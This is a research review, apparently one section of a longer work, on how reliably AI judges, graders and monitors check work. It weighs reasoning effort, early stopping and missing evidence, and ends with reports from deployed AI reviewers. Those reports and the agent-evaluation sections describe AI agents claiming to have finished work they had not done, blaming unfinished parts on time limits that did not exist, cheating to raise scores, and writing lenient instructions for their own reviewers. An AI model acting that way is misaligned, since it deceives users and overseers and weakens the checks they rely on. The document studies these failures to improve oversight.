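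Zhang and Conrad (2014) found in *Speeding in Web Surveys* that members of a Dutch panel sped on an average of about 15 of 54 questions. People who sped more also straightlined more, meaning they gave the same answer to every item in a set, and the link was strongest among less educated respondents. This is roughly what Krosnick's theory predicts if low effort causes both. Part of the link may not reflect low effort, though, since someone whose honest answer is the same for every item can also answer quickly.

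Experiments that change people's speed provide better evidence. *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback* reports six experiments in which respondents who answered too fast saw a message asking them to take their time. They slowed down on later questions and straightlined less, and one key subgroup did better on simple arithmetic.

Some studies have found that removing fast respondents hardly changes a survey's estimates. A small share of random answers has little effect on an average. If 60 percent of careful respondents would say yes to a question and 5 percent of the sample answers yes or no at random, the estimate falls only to 59.5 percent. But people act on a grader's verdicts one at a time. If a code reviewer rushes 5 percent of its reviews, its approval rate may barely move, but one of those reviews could let through a security hole.

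### What to measure in a model

Response time is a poor measure of an AI grader's care, because it depends on the hardware, the provider and the number of requests running at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary LLM judges with "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. A decision model called Jev got through nine sets of graded work in 29 seconds, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 6,298 seconds. For a second decision model, the provider's limit on requests per second accounted for most of the time.

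The number of reasoning tokens tracks the work done more closely and is the standard measure in this field, although *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls it a coarse proxy. It is especially poor for comparing models. On one legal reasoning task in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), a Qwen3 model averaged 9,596 tokens and got 78.7 percent right, while GPT-5 averaged 3,189 and got 92.1 percent right. Models also often used more tokens on answers they got wrong. A long response may therefore mean that the model was struggling, whereas survey researchers usually worry about short responses.

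A model can also use reasoning tokens on text that does no checking. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, turned the small model Qwen3.5-4B into a decision model like Jev and let it reason for up to a fixed number of tokens before choosing. Without reasoning, it got 81.4 percent of 231 test items right. Limits of up to 256 tokens brought no significant gain, because the model used its first tokens to restate the task. Accuracy rose steadily beyond 512 tokens and reached 94.8 percent at 4,096.

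An experimenter who had compared no reasoning with 256 tokens would have concluded that effort made no difference. (The researchers set the cut-off, so the model was not satisficing, and the test covered many kinds of decision besides grading.)

For a grader with tools, it is more informative to count the sources it opened, the tests it ran or the claims it examined. Each item should count only once, since opening the same source five times is not five checks. The counts can still mislead if the grader opens a file and ignores it, but they would show that the grader of the ten-claim report never opened source seven.

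### Grading proofs at different effort settings

Many models now have an adjustable effort setting, which lets researchers change how much a judge reasons while keeping everything else the same. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used this setting to test judges on Olympiad proofs that experts had marked from 0 to 7. Each judge saw the problem, a correct reference solution and the proof. A mark of 6 or 7 counted as a pass, and the main measure was how often the judge and the expert agreed on pass or fail.

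At its default setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof and agreed with the experts on 84.0% of 200 proofs. At the high setting, it used about 10,400 tokens per proof and its agreement rate was the same, while the cost of grading the set rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten verdicts changed, with five moving into agreement with the experts and five moving out of it.

So Gemini's remaining errors on these proofs probably don't come from stopping too soon. The result doesn't show that Gemini would do as well with less than its default reasoning effort. With only 200 proofs, the experiment could also have missed a true change of about three percentage points.

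By contrast, agreement for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 0.72 at minimal effort to 0.84 at the highest setting on another 200 proofs. Grayzel's counts imply that a grader that failed every proof in this sample without reading it would have scored about 0.685, barely below the model's score at minimal effort. Four runs at the highest setting on a different sample ranged from 0.83 to 0.88, so a 12-point gain is unlikely to be chance.

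Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had experts mark each of 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by leading models, and then asked other models to mark the same steps. They scored the judges by

balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR ÷ (TPR + TNR)

TPR is the share of sound steps that the judge accepts, and TNR is the share of flawed steps that it rejects. A judge that accepts every step scores zero. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased GPT-OSS-120B's score from 61.5 to 74.6 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B's score from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5 gained 12.3 percent relative to its low-effort score.

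These gains could come from a change of threshold rather than better discrimination. At high effort, GPT-OSS-120B's scores imply that it accepted about 95 percent of sound steps and caught about 62 percent of flawed ones. A more lenient judge with nearly the same d′ might accept 98 percent of sound steps and catch 45 percent of flawed ones. Its balanced F1 would be 61.7, almost the same as GPT-OSS-120B's at low effort. Grayzel's agreement measure has a similar weakness, since a judge that passes too many proofs can increase its agreement just by becoming stricter.

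Pandit and colleagues also used the extra computation to run GPT-OSS-20B between 4 and 16 times at low effort and took the majority verdict. This didn't meaningfully improve on a single run, as one would expect if every run tends to make the same mistakes. The high setting therefore does more than average out the errors of low-effort runs.

### Turning reasoning on and off

Comparing two answers avoids the threshold problem, because a judge that has to pick the better answer, and sees each pair in both orders, can't improve simply by becoming stricter. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models this way in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners. They ran each model with reasoning on and off, and also tested the non-reasoning judge with a rubric. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for the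 largest and smallest models. Guessing would get 50 percent.

| Model and task | No reasoning | Rubric, no reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary chat | 95.1 | 93.2 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, difficult chat | 60.1 | 68.9 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, safety | 84.2 | 95.3 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics and code | 77.1 | 78.5 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, difficult chat | 44.5 | 44.7 | 46.6 |
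| Qwen3 0.6B, safety | 47.8 | 44.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, mathematics and code | 51.5 | 51.7 | 70.3 |

With reasoning, the 4B model gained 10.5 points on average, using 1.82 times the computation. It could evidently do better than it did in its quick verdicts, especially on the harder comparisons. The 0.6B model stayed below 50 percent on difficult chat and safety even with reasoning, which suggests that it lacked the ability. Yet it improved by almost 19 points on mathematics and code, so the same judge can be limited by effort on one task and by ability on another.

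On safety, the rubric helped the 4B model more than reasoning did. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, which is to apply a specific policy. If a judge lacks the policy's definition of a good refusal, reasoning for longer won't supply it.

Reasoning also made the 4B model less sensitive to irrelevant cues. When the order of the answers changed, its verdict stayed the same 91 percent of the time with reasoning, compared with 83 percent without. When the researchers added a line claiming that 90 percent of people preferred one answer, its consistency was 92 percent with reasoning and 87 percent without. This suggests that judges use such cues partly as a substitute for close reading. The cues still had some influence with reasoning, so some of the bias probably has another cause.

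In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on three benchmarks, using Qwen3 models of up to eight billion parameters. Reasoning again helped most in mathematics and coding, where a judge has to work through intermediate steps. It helped little on safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes lowered accuracy there.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) seems to contradict this. It had 13 small models judge whether answers were correct, using either 10 tokens or 8,192. Eight did better with 10 tokens on mathematics, while eight did better with the larger budget on general tasks. For example, the larger budget took Qwen3-4B from 71 to 95 percent on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

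The likely explanation is that Laddha and colleagues gave the judges the correct answer. Checking a mathematics solution then means comparing two numbers, which takes hardly any reasoning. The judges in *Reasoning Is Not Free* had to find the error themselves. The scoring may also have penalized careful judges, because it counted a solution as correct if the final answer was right. A judge that rejected such a solution for a real mistake in the working got no credit. The prompts also differed, and the short one told the judge to look only at the final answer.

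These studies all tested small models with reasoning switched off or capped. They show how much accuracy a judge loses when it answers immediately. A judge that is free to reason and stops on its own may lose less.

### Rubric grading at medium and high effort

Rao and Callison-Burch tested cheaper commercial models at settings closer to normal use. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as judges, at medium effort and again at high effort. The judges marked 5,003 combinations of a piece of work and a rubric criterion. The work included student essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies.

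The change did not alter the paper's main conclusions. At both settings, the decision models could often replace the LLM judges, and the two kinds of judge tended to make the same mistakes. In the main runs, when Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same answer 96 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have done so about 50 percent of the time.

That overlap is hard to explain by early stopping. Jev writes out no reasoning, so if the LLM judges' errors came from reasoning too little, more effort should have pulled their verdicts away from Jev's. On most of the criteria with graded levels, the judges gave lower ratings than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the rubric never stated. These judges may therefore have lacked information, like the safety judge without a policy. But the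 study compares kinds of judge and doesn't isolate effort, so it doesn't rule out modest gains from the higher setting.

### Where models spend their reasoning

A judge can use many tokens and still neglect the part that contains the error. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how models divide their reasoning among several problems. They gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with points marked beside each question and one token budget for the whole exam. The models could answer in any order and skip questions. To measure how many tokens the models used on each question, the researchers counted the text after each question's label toward that question.

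The models mostly worked from top to bottom. They spent less reasoning on later questions, especially in longer exams. The average correlation between a question's position and the tokens spent on it went from −0.17 with 5 questions to −0.48 with 20. Point values made almost no difference, with correlations between 0 and 0.11. The five models the researchers ran themselves did substantial work on 80 percent of the questions in the short exams but only 40 percent in the long ones.

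The models also used much of their reasoning on questions they could not get right. In one set of 10-question exams, 32 percent of the tokens went to questions that the same model got wrong even when it had up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone. Asking the models to plan their budget raised the share of questions they worked on in the long exams from 40 to 54 percent, but they still largely followed the printed order and ignored how many points each question was worth.

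A model grading ten claims under one budget might do the same, examining the first few at length and the last few barely or not at all. Its log would look like that of a satisficing grader, but the cause would be nearly the opposite. The exam-takers ran out of tokens because they stayed too long on early questions, whereas a satisficing grader moves on once it has a good enough answer. A researcher who finds that a grader skipped the later claims therefore needs to know how much of its budget was left. If none was left, the grader failed to ration its effort, and grading each claim in a separate call might solve the problem.

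Fan and colleagues compared giving models one budget for a whole exam with giving each question an equal share of that budget in a separate call. In the 20-question exams, all seven models did worse with the shared budget, by 5 points on average. In the 5-question exams, the shared budget was slightly better, since a model could use what it saved on an easy question for a harder one.

### When more reasoning makes things worse

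Longer reasoning can turn a right answer into a wrong one, which researchers call overthinking. Accuracy typically rises with reasoning length, peaks and then falls, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, measured how accuracy changes with reasoning length by controlling when a model stopped. If it tried to finish before reaching its token budget, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. On 60 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-32B got 28.2 percent right with a budget of 500 tokens, 55.8 percent with 12,000 and 54.9 percent with 16,000. On another set, sorted by difficulty, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest.

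In one case the model had correctly counted 220 arrangements after 4,000 tokens, but it then changed its answer to 198 to correct for supposed double counting. Zhou and colleagues report that such reversals heavily outnumber corrections at long budgets, but their totals don't fit their accuracy figures. They count 79 reversals and 24 corrections after 12,000 tokens. On 60 problems, a net loss of 55 right answers would have cut accuracy by more than 90 points. They report a fall of only 0.9 points, which is safer evidence than the totals.

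Commercial effort settings have similar limits. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), moving GPT-5.2 from medium to its top setting raised its score by 1.5 points on a general knowledge test and lowered it by half a point on a programming test. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that higher effort raised accuracy overall, but models frequently failed tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. Some of these failures would also occur if the same setting were run twice, because models don't give the same answer every time. On tasks easy enough for every setting to solve, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

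Most of this evidence comes from models solving problems, but judges can overthink too. Zhang and colleagues describe cases where reasoning led a judge to consider irrelevant factors and choose the worse answer. Five of Gemini's verdicts on proofs also went from right to wrong at the higher setting. Average accuracy can therefore stay the same when extra checking fixes some errors and introduces others.

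### Is checking easier than solving?

When extra reasoning doesn't help, the judge may be unable to do the task. How plausible this is depends partly on whether a model that can solve a problem can also check a solution to it, and studies disagree on that.

Pandit and colleagues found that checking was easier than solving. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 marked their own solutions, the share of steps each model judged accurately was consistently higher than the share it had got right. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems, where models were often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks. They were better at accepting correct work than at rejecting incorrect work, and they missed small errors in solutions that were nearly right.

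The comparison in *Hard2Verify* can make checking look easier than solving even when the judge misses most errors. If six of a solution's ten steps are right, the model's solving score is 60 percent. A judge that approves all ten steps without reading them also scores 60 percent, because it is right about the six correct steps. If it catches just one of the four errors and raises no false alarms, it scores 70 percent, which is higher than the solving score.

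The mix of right and wrong solutions also matters. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of problems and, when judging solutions, accepts 95 percent of correct ones and rejects 50 percent of incorrect ones. When it judges its own solutions, 80 percent of which are correct, it is right 86 percent of the time, so checking seems easier than solving. On a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, it is right 72.5 percent of the time, so checking seems harder. Its ability is the same in both cases, and it misses half the errors in each.

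*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models check logical and mathematical work more easily than answers that depend on remembering facts, and that they are biased towards accepting solutions that resemble their own. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that, in general, models that are better at solving problems are also better at checking them, and the errors of weaker models are easier to detect.

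The weaker judges in *Hard2Verify* show how closely inability can resemble satisficing. They approved almost every step. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98 percent of sound steps and caught only 14 percent of flawed ones. From the verdicts alone, one might conclude that it hardly looked. But the judges' ranking roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues ran every reasoning model at its highest setting. A judge that can't follow a proof has no specific objection to make, and if it passes whatever it can't fault, it will pass nearly everything. (GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so a lack of effort may have contributed in its case.)

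More careful inspection also helped some judges more than others, since checking each step is useful only if the judge can tell correct steps from incorrect ones. Pandit and colleagues asked judges to identify the first error in a solution, and separately derived it from the judges' verdicts on every step. The step-by-step method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 from 52 to 63, but lowered that of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, from 45 to 34.

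### Which results point to early stopping

GPT-OSS-120B is the best candidate for a judge that stops early. A low effort setting asks for brevity but still lets the model decide when it has done enough, and at that setting it gave many wrong verdicts that it could avoid at a higher one. The larger Qwen3 judges and the clinical judges with plain prompts in Fox and colleagues' rerun also performed below their ability. But the researchers had turned reasoning off in those experiments, so the judges could not choose to keep reasoning.

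When Gemini 3.1 Pro grades proofs with a reference solution, the evidence suggests that early stopping is not the main cause of error, at least at the default setting and above. Inability better explains the errors of the smallest Qwen3 model, at 0.6B parameters, on difficult chat and safety tasks. Neither finding necessarily applies to other tasks, as the 0.6B model's gains in mathematics and code show.

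The rubric study shows that judges share errors at both effort levels, but it does not establish what causes those errors. The mathematics results in *SLMJury* come from a task with little to check. The exams in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* measured how models ration a limited budget, not whether they stop before using it up.

A more direct test would adapt the method that Zhou and colleagues used on problem-solvers. The experimenter would give a judge a mix of sound and flawed work, record its verdicts when it was ready to give them, and then make it continue. If the judge became better at telling sound work from flawed work, it had stopped too early. If its verdicts only changed at random, or it began to reject sound work as well, it had stopped at about the right time.

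## Tests of judges and monitors on long agent runs

Most of the judges described so far had only a short text to read. A judge of an AI agent may have to decide whether a run of more than a hundred steps did what the user asked, and it may have to open screenshots, logs and files one at a time to see the evidence.

### Why long runs invite early stopping

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for such judges, built from 166 hours of screen recordings of people at work. The median item has 121 steps, and 83 items have at least 200. In one 115-step item, the instruction is to draw a logo with a triangle, but the person in the recording draws a pentagon. The recoloring and export that follow match the instruction, so the run looks successful unless the judge checks the shape.

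An agent may also end its run by reporting success. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents sometimes report completion after doing only part of the task, and that an edit can look right on screen without having been saved. Reading the report takes the judge almost no effort, whereas checking each file takes another tool call. If an agent claims success whether or not it succeeded, the claim is no evidence that it did, and should not make the judge less likely to check.

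Errors tend to enter a long run early and surface late, so a judge that reads only the last few steps will often miss where the run went wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs. In the 88 runs from their main collection, the error typically entered 18 percent of the way through, and the median gap before it surfaced was two-thirds of the run.

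In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent assigned to verify distances to gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. These were agents doing the work, not outside judges, and an LLM annotated the runs without a systematic human check.

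### How an agentic judge gathers evidence

The judge in VeriCUA follows a fixed procedure. If the user asked an agent to save a note with a certain text, the judge first looks around the application to learn where it stores notes. It then lists requirements and marks as "hard" those the instruction demands, which here are that the note has the right text and is saved.

For each unsettled requirement, the judge picks a check, such as opening a screenshot, enlarging part of it, reading a file or querying a database. It chooses the next check based on what it finds. For example, a screenshot may show that the text is right but not that the agent saved it, so the judge reads the file. The software around the judge logs every check and rejects any finding that cites a check the judge never ran.

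The judge stops when it has settled all the hard requirements or used up its budget. It can count a requirement as met only on direct evidence of the result. The agent's completion message may suggest where to look, but it can't settle a requirement. To count a requirement as unmet, the judge needs matching evidence from separate checks. Any other requirement stays "unknown", and a judge with access to the live machine then abstains unless another requirement has clearly failed. This stopping rule still sets an aspiration level in Simon's sense, but for each requirement instead of for an overall impression. The judge can still stop too soon if it leaves a requirement off its list.

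On the desktop tasks of OSWorld, this judge accepted 13.9 percent of failed runs, while a judge that assessed each run in a single call to the same model accepted 27.9 percent. On the phone tasks of AndroidWorld, the rates were 7.7 and 15.4 percent. Some of the difference arises because abstentions count as rejections. But this judge accepted almost as many successful runs as the single-call judge on OSWorld (71.3 against 75.0 percent) and more on AndroidWorld (87.9 against 69.7 percent), so it was better at telling successful runs from failed ones. It could also open files that the single-call judge could not, so the comparison doesn't show that the single-call judge stopped early.

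### Reading everything or choosing what to open

Lù and colleagues compared judges that received the whole run at once with judges that used tools to choose which screenshots to open. They made the failed runs by recording people carrying out two similar instructions and swapping the recordings. The table shows error rates on the 528 hardest items for four of the eight models tested both ways.

| Model | Errors on failed runs, whole run supplied | Errors on failed runs, judge chooses | Errors on valid runs, whole run supplied | Errors on valid runs, judge chooses |
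|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 10.0% | 43.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.3% | 10.3% | 30.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 38.5% | 34.6% | 6.2% | 24.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.9% | 68.1% | 37.0% | 38.3% |

Six of the eight models made fewer errors on failed runs when they chose what to open. If choosing had led judges to stop early, they should have wrongly accepted more of these runs. Qwen did worse overall with tools, but only because it rejected more valid runs, which isn't the error we would expect from stopping early.

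The two Gemma models do fit the prediction. Gemma 4 31B made far more errors on failed runs when it had to choose, and hardly any more on valid ones. It could have stopped after a few screenshots, or it may have been bad at using the tools. Unusable replies also count as errors. To tell these apart, one would need to know which screenshots it opened. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean for Qwen and Gemini either, because they received merged screenshots when they got the whole run.)

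### Code checks and an LLM judge on 120 runs

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares an LLM judge with programs that inspect the result directly. It has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. Each application has code that reads its files, databases and settings to check whether the agent did what the task required.

The LLM judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions and picked a few steps likely to contain evidence for each item on a checklist. It then scored each item from the screenshots of those steps, and could retrieve more if they were not enough. Human annotators assessed the same 120 finished runs. The code checks matched their verdict on 113 runs, and the LLM judge matched it on 95. The gap was smaller on single checklist items, where the code checks agreed with the annotators 97.3 percent of the time and the LLM judge 92.2 percent. The benchmark's tasks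 have about seven items on average, and one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole run.

Wei and colleagues describe two kinds of failure behind the gap, but they don't count how many of the judge's 25 disagreements were of each kind. In one, the error is too small to notice in a screenshot. In their example, an agent typed "alpha beta" into one spreadsheet cell instead of putting the two words in adjacent cells. In the other, the evidence is outside the visible part of the screen, such as an error message further up in a terminal window.

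In both kinds of case, it is unclear whether the judge could not see the evidence or did not look for it. The judge had a picture of the spreadsheet, but perhaps not at a readable size. The error message may have appeared in an earlier screenshot that the judge could have retrieved, or in none at all. If the deciding fact was only in a file, more effort would not have helped, because the judge could open only screenshots. The judge also relied on the agent's own account to choose which steps to check, so if the agent didn't notice its mistake, the judge would have had no reason to look there. The 25 disagreements are therefore an upper limit on early stopping in this test, and the true number could be zero.

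The comparison also somewhat favors code. The benchmark leaves out 17 tasks that code could not fully check, and the code checks had already gone through a round of repairs. Before the repairs, they agreed with the annotators 85.2 percent of the time, only six points more than the LLM judge. One check for the photo program darktable looked for tags in the wrong database and failed four items that the agent had completed. An LLM judge got all ten items in that task right.

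### Monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, varied the length of a session while controlling whether the monitor had the information it needed. In each session, a customer of a shared service asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states one. The monitor must decide whether it belongs to that customer or leaked from another customer's account. Xu drew two equally plausible values and assigned them to the two customers by coin toss, so the monitor could not work out the answer from the transcript.

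Without more information, the monitors stayed at chance, with average accuracy between 49.6 and 50.3 percent at every length from 2 to 64 turns. Reading these transcripts more carefully would not have improved their accuracy. Telling them to imagine how the request would have gone with different data in the other account didn't help either.

Xu then gave the monitors a real second run of the same request, with different data in the other customer's account, and told them to block the session if the stated value changed. Average accuracy was 90.0 percent on single-turn sessions and 86.3 percent at 16 turns. The average fell smoothly as sessions got longer, but no single model's accuracy did. Five of the seven models stayed level or improved by up to 9 points between 2 and 64 turns. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points and ended barely above chance, which their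 nearly perfect results on short sessions did not predict.

The two models that collapsed had all the evidence, and their replies were capped at 40 tokens, so the failure wasn't satisficing. It shows that a monitor can lose track of evidence in a long transcript even if it makes no choice about when to stop. The sessions were synthetic and the models are old (the set also included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4), so the two-in-seven figure may not hold for current monitors.

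Length can also mean the number of steps that depend on one another, rather than the amount of text. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separated the effects of the two for agents carrying out tasks. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36 percent, and padding the context with extra text did not significantly change that rate. Compressing the context made the decline steeper, cutting the odds by about half with each doubling. The same may not be true for judges, but this result is a reason to be careful about shortening a run before a judge sees it.

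### The same run with part of it hidden

Judges often see a condensed version of a run. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested how this affects verdicts in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, using 2,203 cases from four benchmarks. Each judge assessed a run in full, then with one block replaced by a marker, and then with the block restored. The hidden block was a group of tool operations, work delegated to another agent, or the earlier history of the run. The marker contained no claims about what had happened, so the study tests the effect of missing detail but not of misleading summaries, which could do more damage.

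Across seven models and four ways of judging, judges lost 31.0 percent of the verdicts they had got right on the full run when a group of operations was hidden. They lost 30.9 percent when delegated work was hidden and 20.3 percent when earlier history was hidden. Restoring the hidden material recovered 85.5 percent of the lost verdicts, but judges then got wrong 5.2 percent of those that had stayed correct without it.

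When a group of operations was hidden, 13.4 percent of the verdicts became wrong and 17.7 percent became abstentions or unusable replies. Not all of these losses are mistakes, since abstaining can be the right response to missing evidence. Judges that gave a direct verdict almost never abstained and leaned towards acceptance. On the two benchmarks where this comparison makes sense, hiding operations led them to accept 41.3 percent of the flawed runs they had correctly rejected when they saw the full run, but to reject only 6.6 percent of the sound runs they had correctly accepted.

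One of the four ways of judging let the judge request the hidden block, which the system then supplied exactly. The judges asked for it in only 37.4 percent of cases. With a group of operations hidden, 17.5 percent of their previously correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 15.8 percent for the direct judges, who couldn't ask. (The two figures cover somewhat different sets of runs, since each counts only verdicts that were right to begin with.)

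Of the tests here, this one comes closest to showing a judge that could have checked but didn't. But the judge had instructions not to request the block merely because it was uncertain, and it could not abstain. The totals also don't show whether the wrong verdicts came from cases where it hadn't requested the block. If early stopping caused the errors, they should come from those cases, and the same judge should decide those cases correctly after seeing the block.

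Reconsidering a verdict without new evidence did more harm than good. In another version, the judge audited its first verdict using the same text. With part of the run hidden, the audit corrected 8.7 percent of the verdicts that had been wrong or missing, but spoiled 28.5 percent of the correct ones.

### When the judge's input is incomplete

Sometimes nobody knows that evidence is missing. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a program that turned recorded agent runs into text for a judge. The program copied the agent's messages but left out every tool call. Agents often act through a tool call without writing a message, so 53 of the 60 steps the judges had to assess were blank.

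The system's own checks all passed. Each file matched its recorded hash, a short code computed from its contents. But the system had computed the hashes after the tool calls were gone, so a match showed only that a file hadn't changed since then. Two separate checking programs also reported no problems.

Xia and colleagues put the missing calls back and compared the verdicts. For the results in the table, each judge saw the run up to the step in question, and a step counts as flagged only if the judge called it an error both times it was asked.

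| Judge | Faulty steps flagged (of 30), calls missing | Faulty steps flagged, calls restored | Correct steps flagged (of 30), calls missing | Correct steps flagged, calls restored |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 21 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 19 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 20 | 23 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 21 | 19 | 17 | 7 |

When the calls were missing, Claude Opus 5 flagged only 2 of 30 errors, mainly because it answered that it could not decide for all 26 blank faulty steps. The scoring counted those answers as no flag, which made it look more careless than it was. The two GPT judges and Qwen flagged about as many faulty steps without the calls as with them, but they flagged correct steps much more often when the calls were missing. A test with only faulty steps would have missed this problem.

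### Telling "did not look" from "could not see"

If a judge passes a flawed run, the following procedure can help separate early stopping from missing evidence and the other rival explanations:

1. Log every file, screenshot and message the judge opened, exactly as it received them, and how much of its budget was left when it stopped.
2. Find the deciding evidence in the original record of the run, and confirm that the judge had received it or could have opened it.
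3. Run the judge again with nothing changed.
4. Run it again with the evidence placed in front of it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on sound runs, to see whether the judge has only become more suspicious.

Step 2 requires checking that the evidence reached the judge, not just that it appears in the original record, because the software that passes the record to the judge may have dropped it. Xia and colleagues recommend testing this software with a step that contains only a tool call and checking that the call reaches the judge. If the judge could inspect a live machine, the experimenter also needs a saved copy of the machine's state, since a file may have changed after the judge finished.

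Step 3 is necessary because some verdicts change without any new evidence. Sheshanarayana and Goli tested this with two models on two of their benchmarks. Asking again recovered 22.5 to 33.1 percent of the lost verdicts, while restoring the exact evidence recovered 73.6 to 82.5 percent. Restoring only the names of the actions and tools, without their contents, recovered a share in between. So if restoring the evidence corrects 80 of 100 missed verdicts and a plain rerun corrects 25, the evidence accounts for roughly 55 of the corrections. Restoring a whole block of the run, as they did, also helps because the judge still has to find the deciding line.

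| Was the evidence within reach? | Did the judge open it? | Does showing it correct the verdict? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | The judge could not see it |
| Yes | No | Yes | The judge did not look, and stopped early if it had budget left |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The judge read it carelessly or lost it among other material |
| Yes | Yes | No | The judge could not interpret it, or discounted it |

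If a judge opened the evidence, its written reasoning may show how it used it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave agentic judges a prompt that already contained someone else's verdict. The proprietary models failed mainly by collecting the right evidence, stating the right conclusion and then overriding it to match that verdict. The judges that followed a faulty record in the experiment by Shah and colleagues also had the deciding documents in front of them. A log of opened files would suggest that all of these judges had checked the evidence properly.

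The log alone can mislead, as the pentagon example shows. The wrong shape is still visible in the finished logo, so a judge that opened only the last screenshot had evidence of the error. If it passed the run, asking it how many sides the shape has would show whether it could read the image well enough.

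## Reports from deployed AI reviewers

Unlike most experimenters, people who use AI reviewers on real work mostly don't know which errors the reviewer should find. They learn of a missed error only if someone comes across it later. Their reports can reveal failures that no benchmark covers, but rarely show how common those failures are.

One case closely resembles the ten-claim report. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 80 files and asked it to check each one, flag problems and fix what it could. Claude reported that it had finished all 80, but it had opened only 11. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune this story. The account is second-hand and doesn't establish whether Claude had room to continue when it stopped.

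### Reviewers in long autonomous projects

The most detailed account is *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. It draws mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Greenblatt's use of the models was unusual because the tasks were large, very difficult and hard to check, and often ran in a system where a planning agent starts many worker agents and no person steps in. Greenblatt expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary software to see far fewer problems.

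Using a separate AI reviewer helped, and in simple cases it gave a reasonable picture of the work. But in harder projects, a worker agent that started its own reviewer sometimes gave it instructions that made the review much less critical. Such a reviewer may do everything it was asked to do, and it isn't satisficing, because the worker chose the stopping point.

Workers also wrote accounts of their work that convinced reviewers the workers had achieved something when they hadn't. Occasionally this worked even on a reviewer told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Workers blamed unfinished parts on time limits that didn't exist, and AI reviewers often accepted the excuse. A persuasive account may give the reviewer an answer that seems good enough, as the faulty record may have done in the experiment by Shah and colleagues. But a reviewer could also read the code, see the cheat and still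 believe the explanation.

Reviewers' ratings reflected real progress surprisingly poorly, partly because runs in which the AI cheated and overstated its results looked better but accomplished less. This matters most when a reviewer picks the best of several attempts. Suppose the AI cheats on two of ten attempts, the reviewer catches each cheat half the time, and any cheat it misses gets the top rating. The reviewer will then pick a cheating attempt three times in four, because that is how often it misses at least one of the two.

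Reviewers were also much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them to look for a specific kind. In one project, several agents worked in parallel on raising a score, and one of them blatantly cheated. Greenblatt asked another model to merge the approaches and describe how they differed. A close reader could have spotted the cheating from the model's summary, but the model didn't flag it, and Greenblatt wasted time tuning the merged result. When Greenblatt asked about cheating, the model immediately confirmed it.

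### Was it early stopping?

Something similar happened with a dataset of questions meant to be answered in several steps. The questions mistakenly included the answer to one of the steps. A model asked to show some of the data presented a tidy sample and mentioned no problems. When asked whether there were any issues, it identified the mistake immediately.

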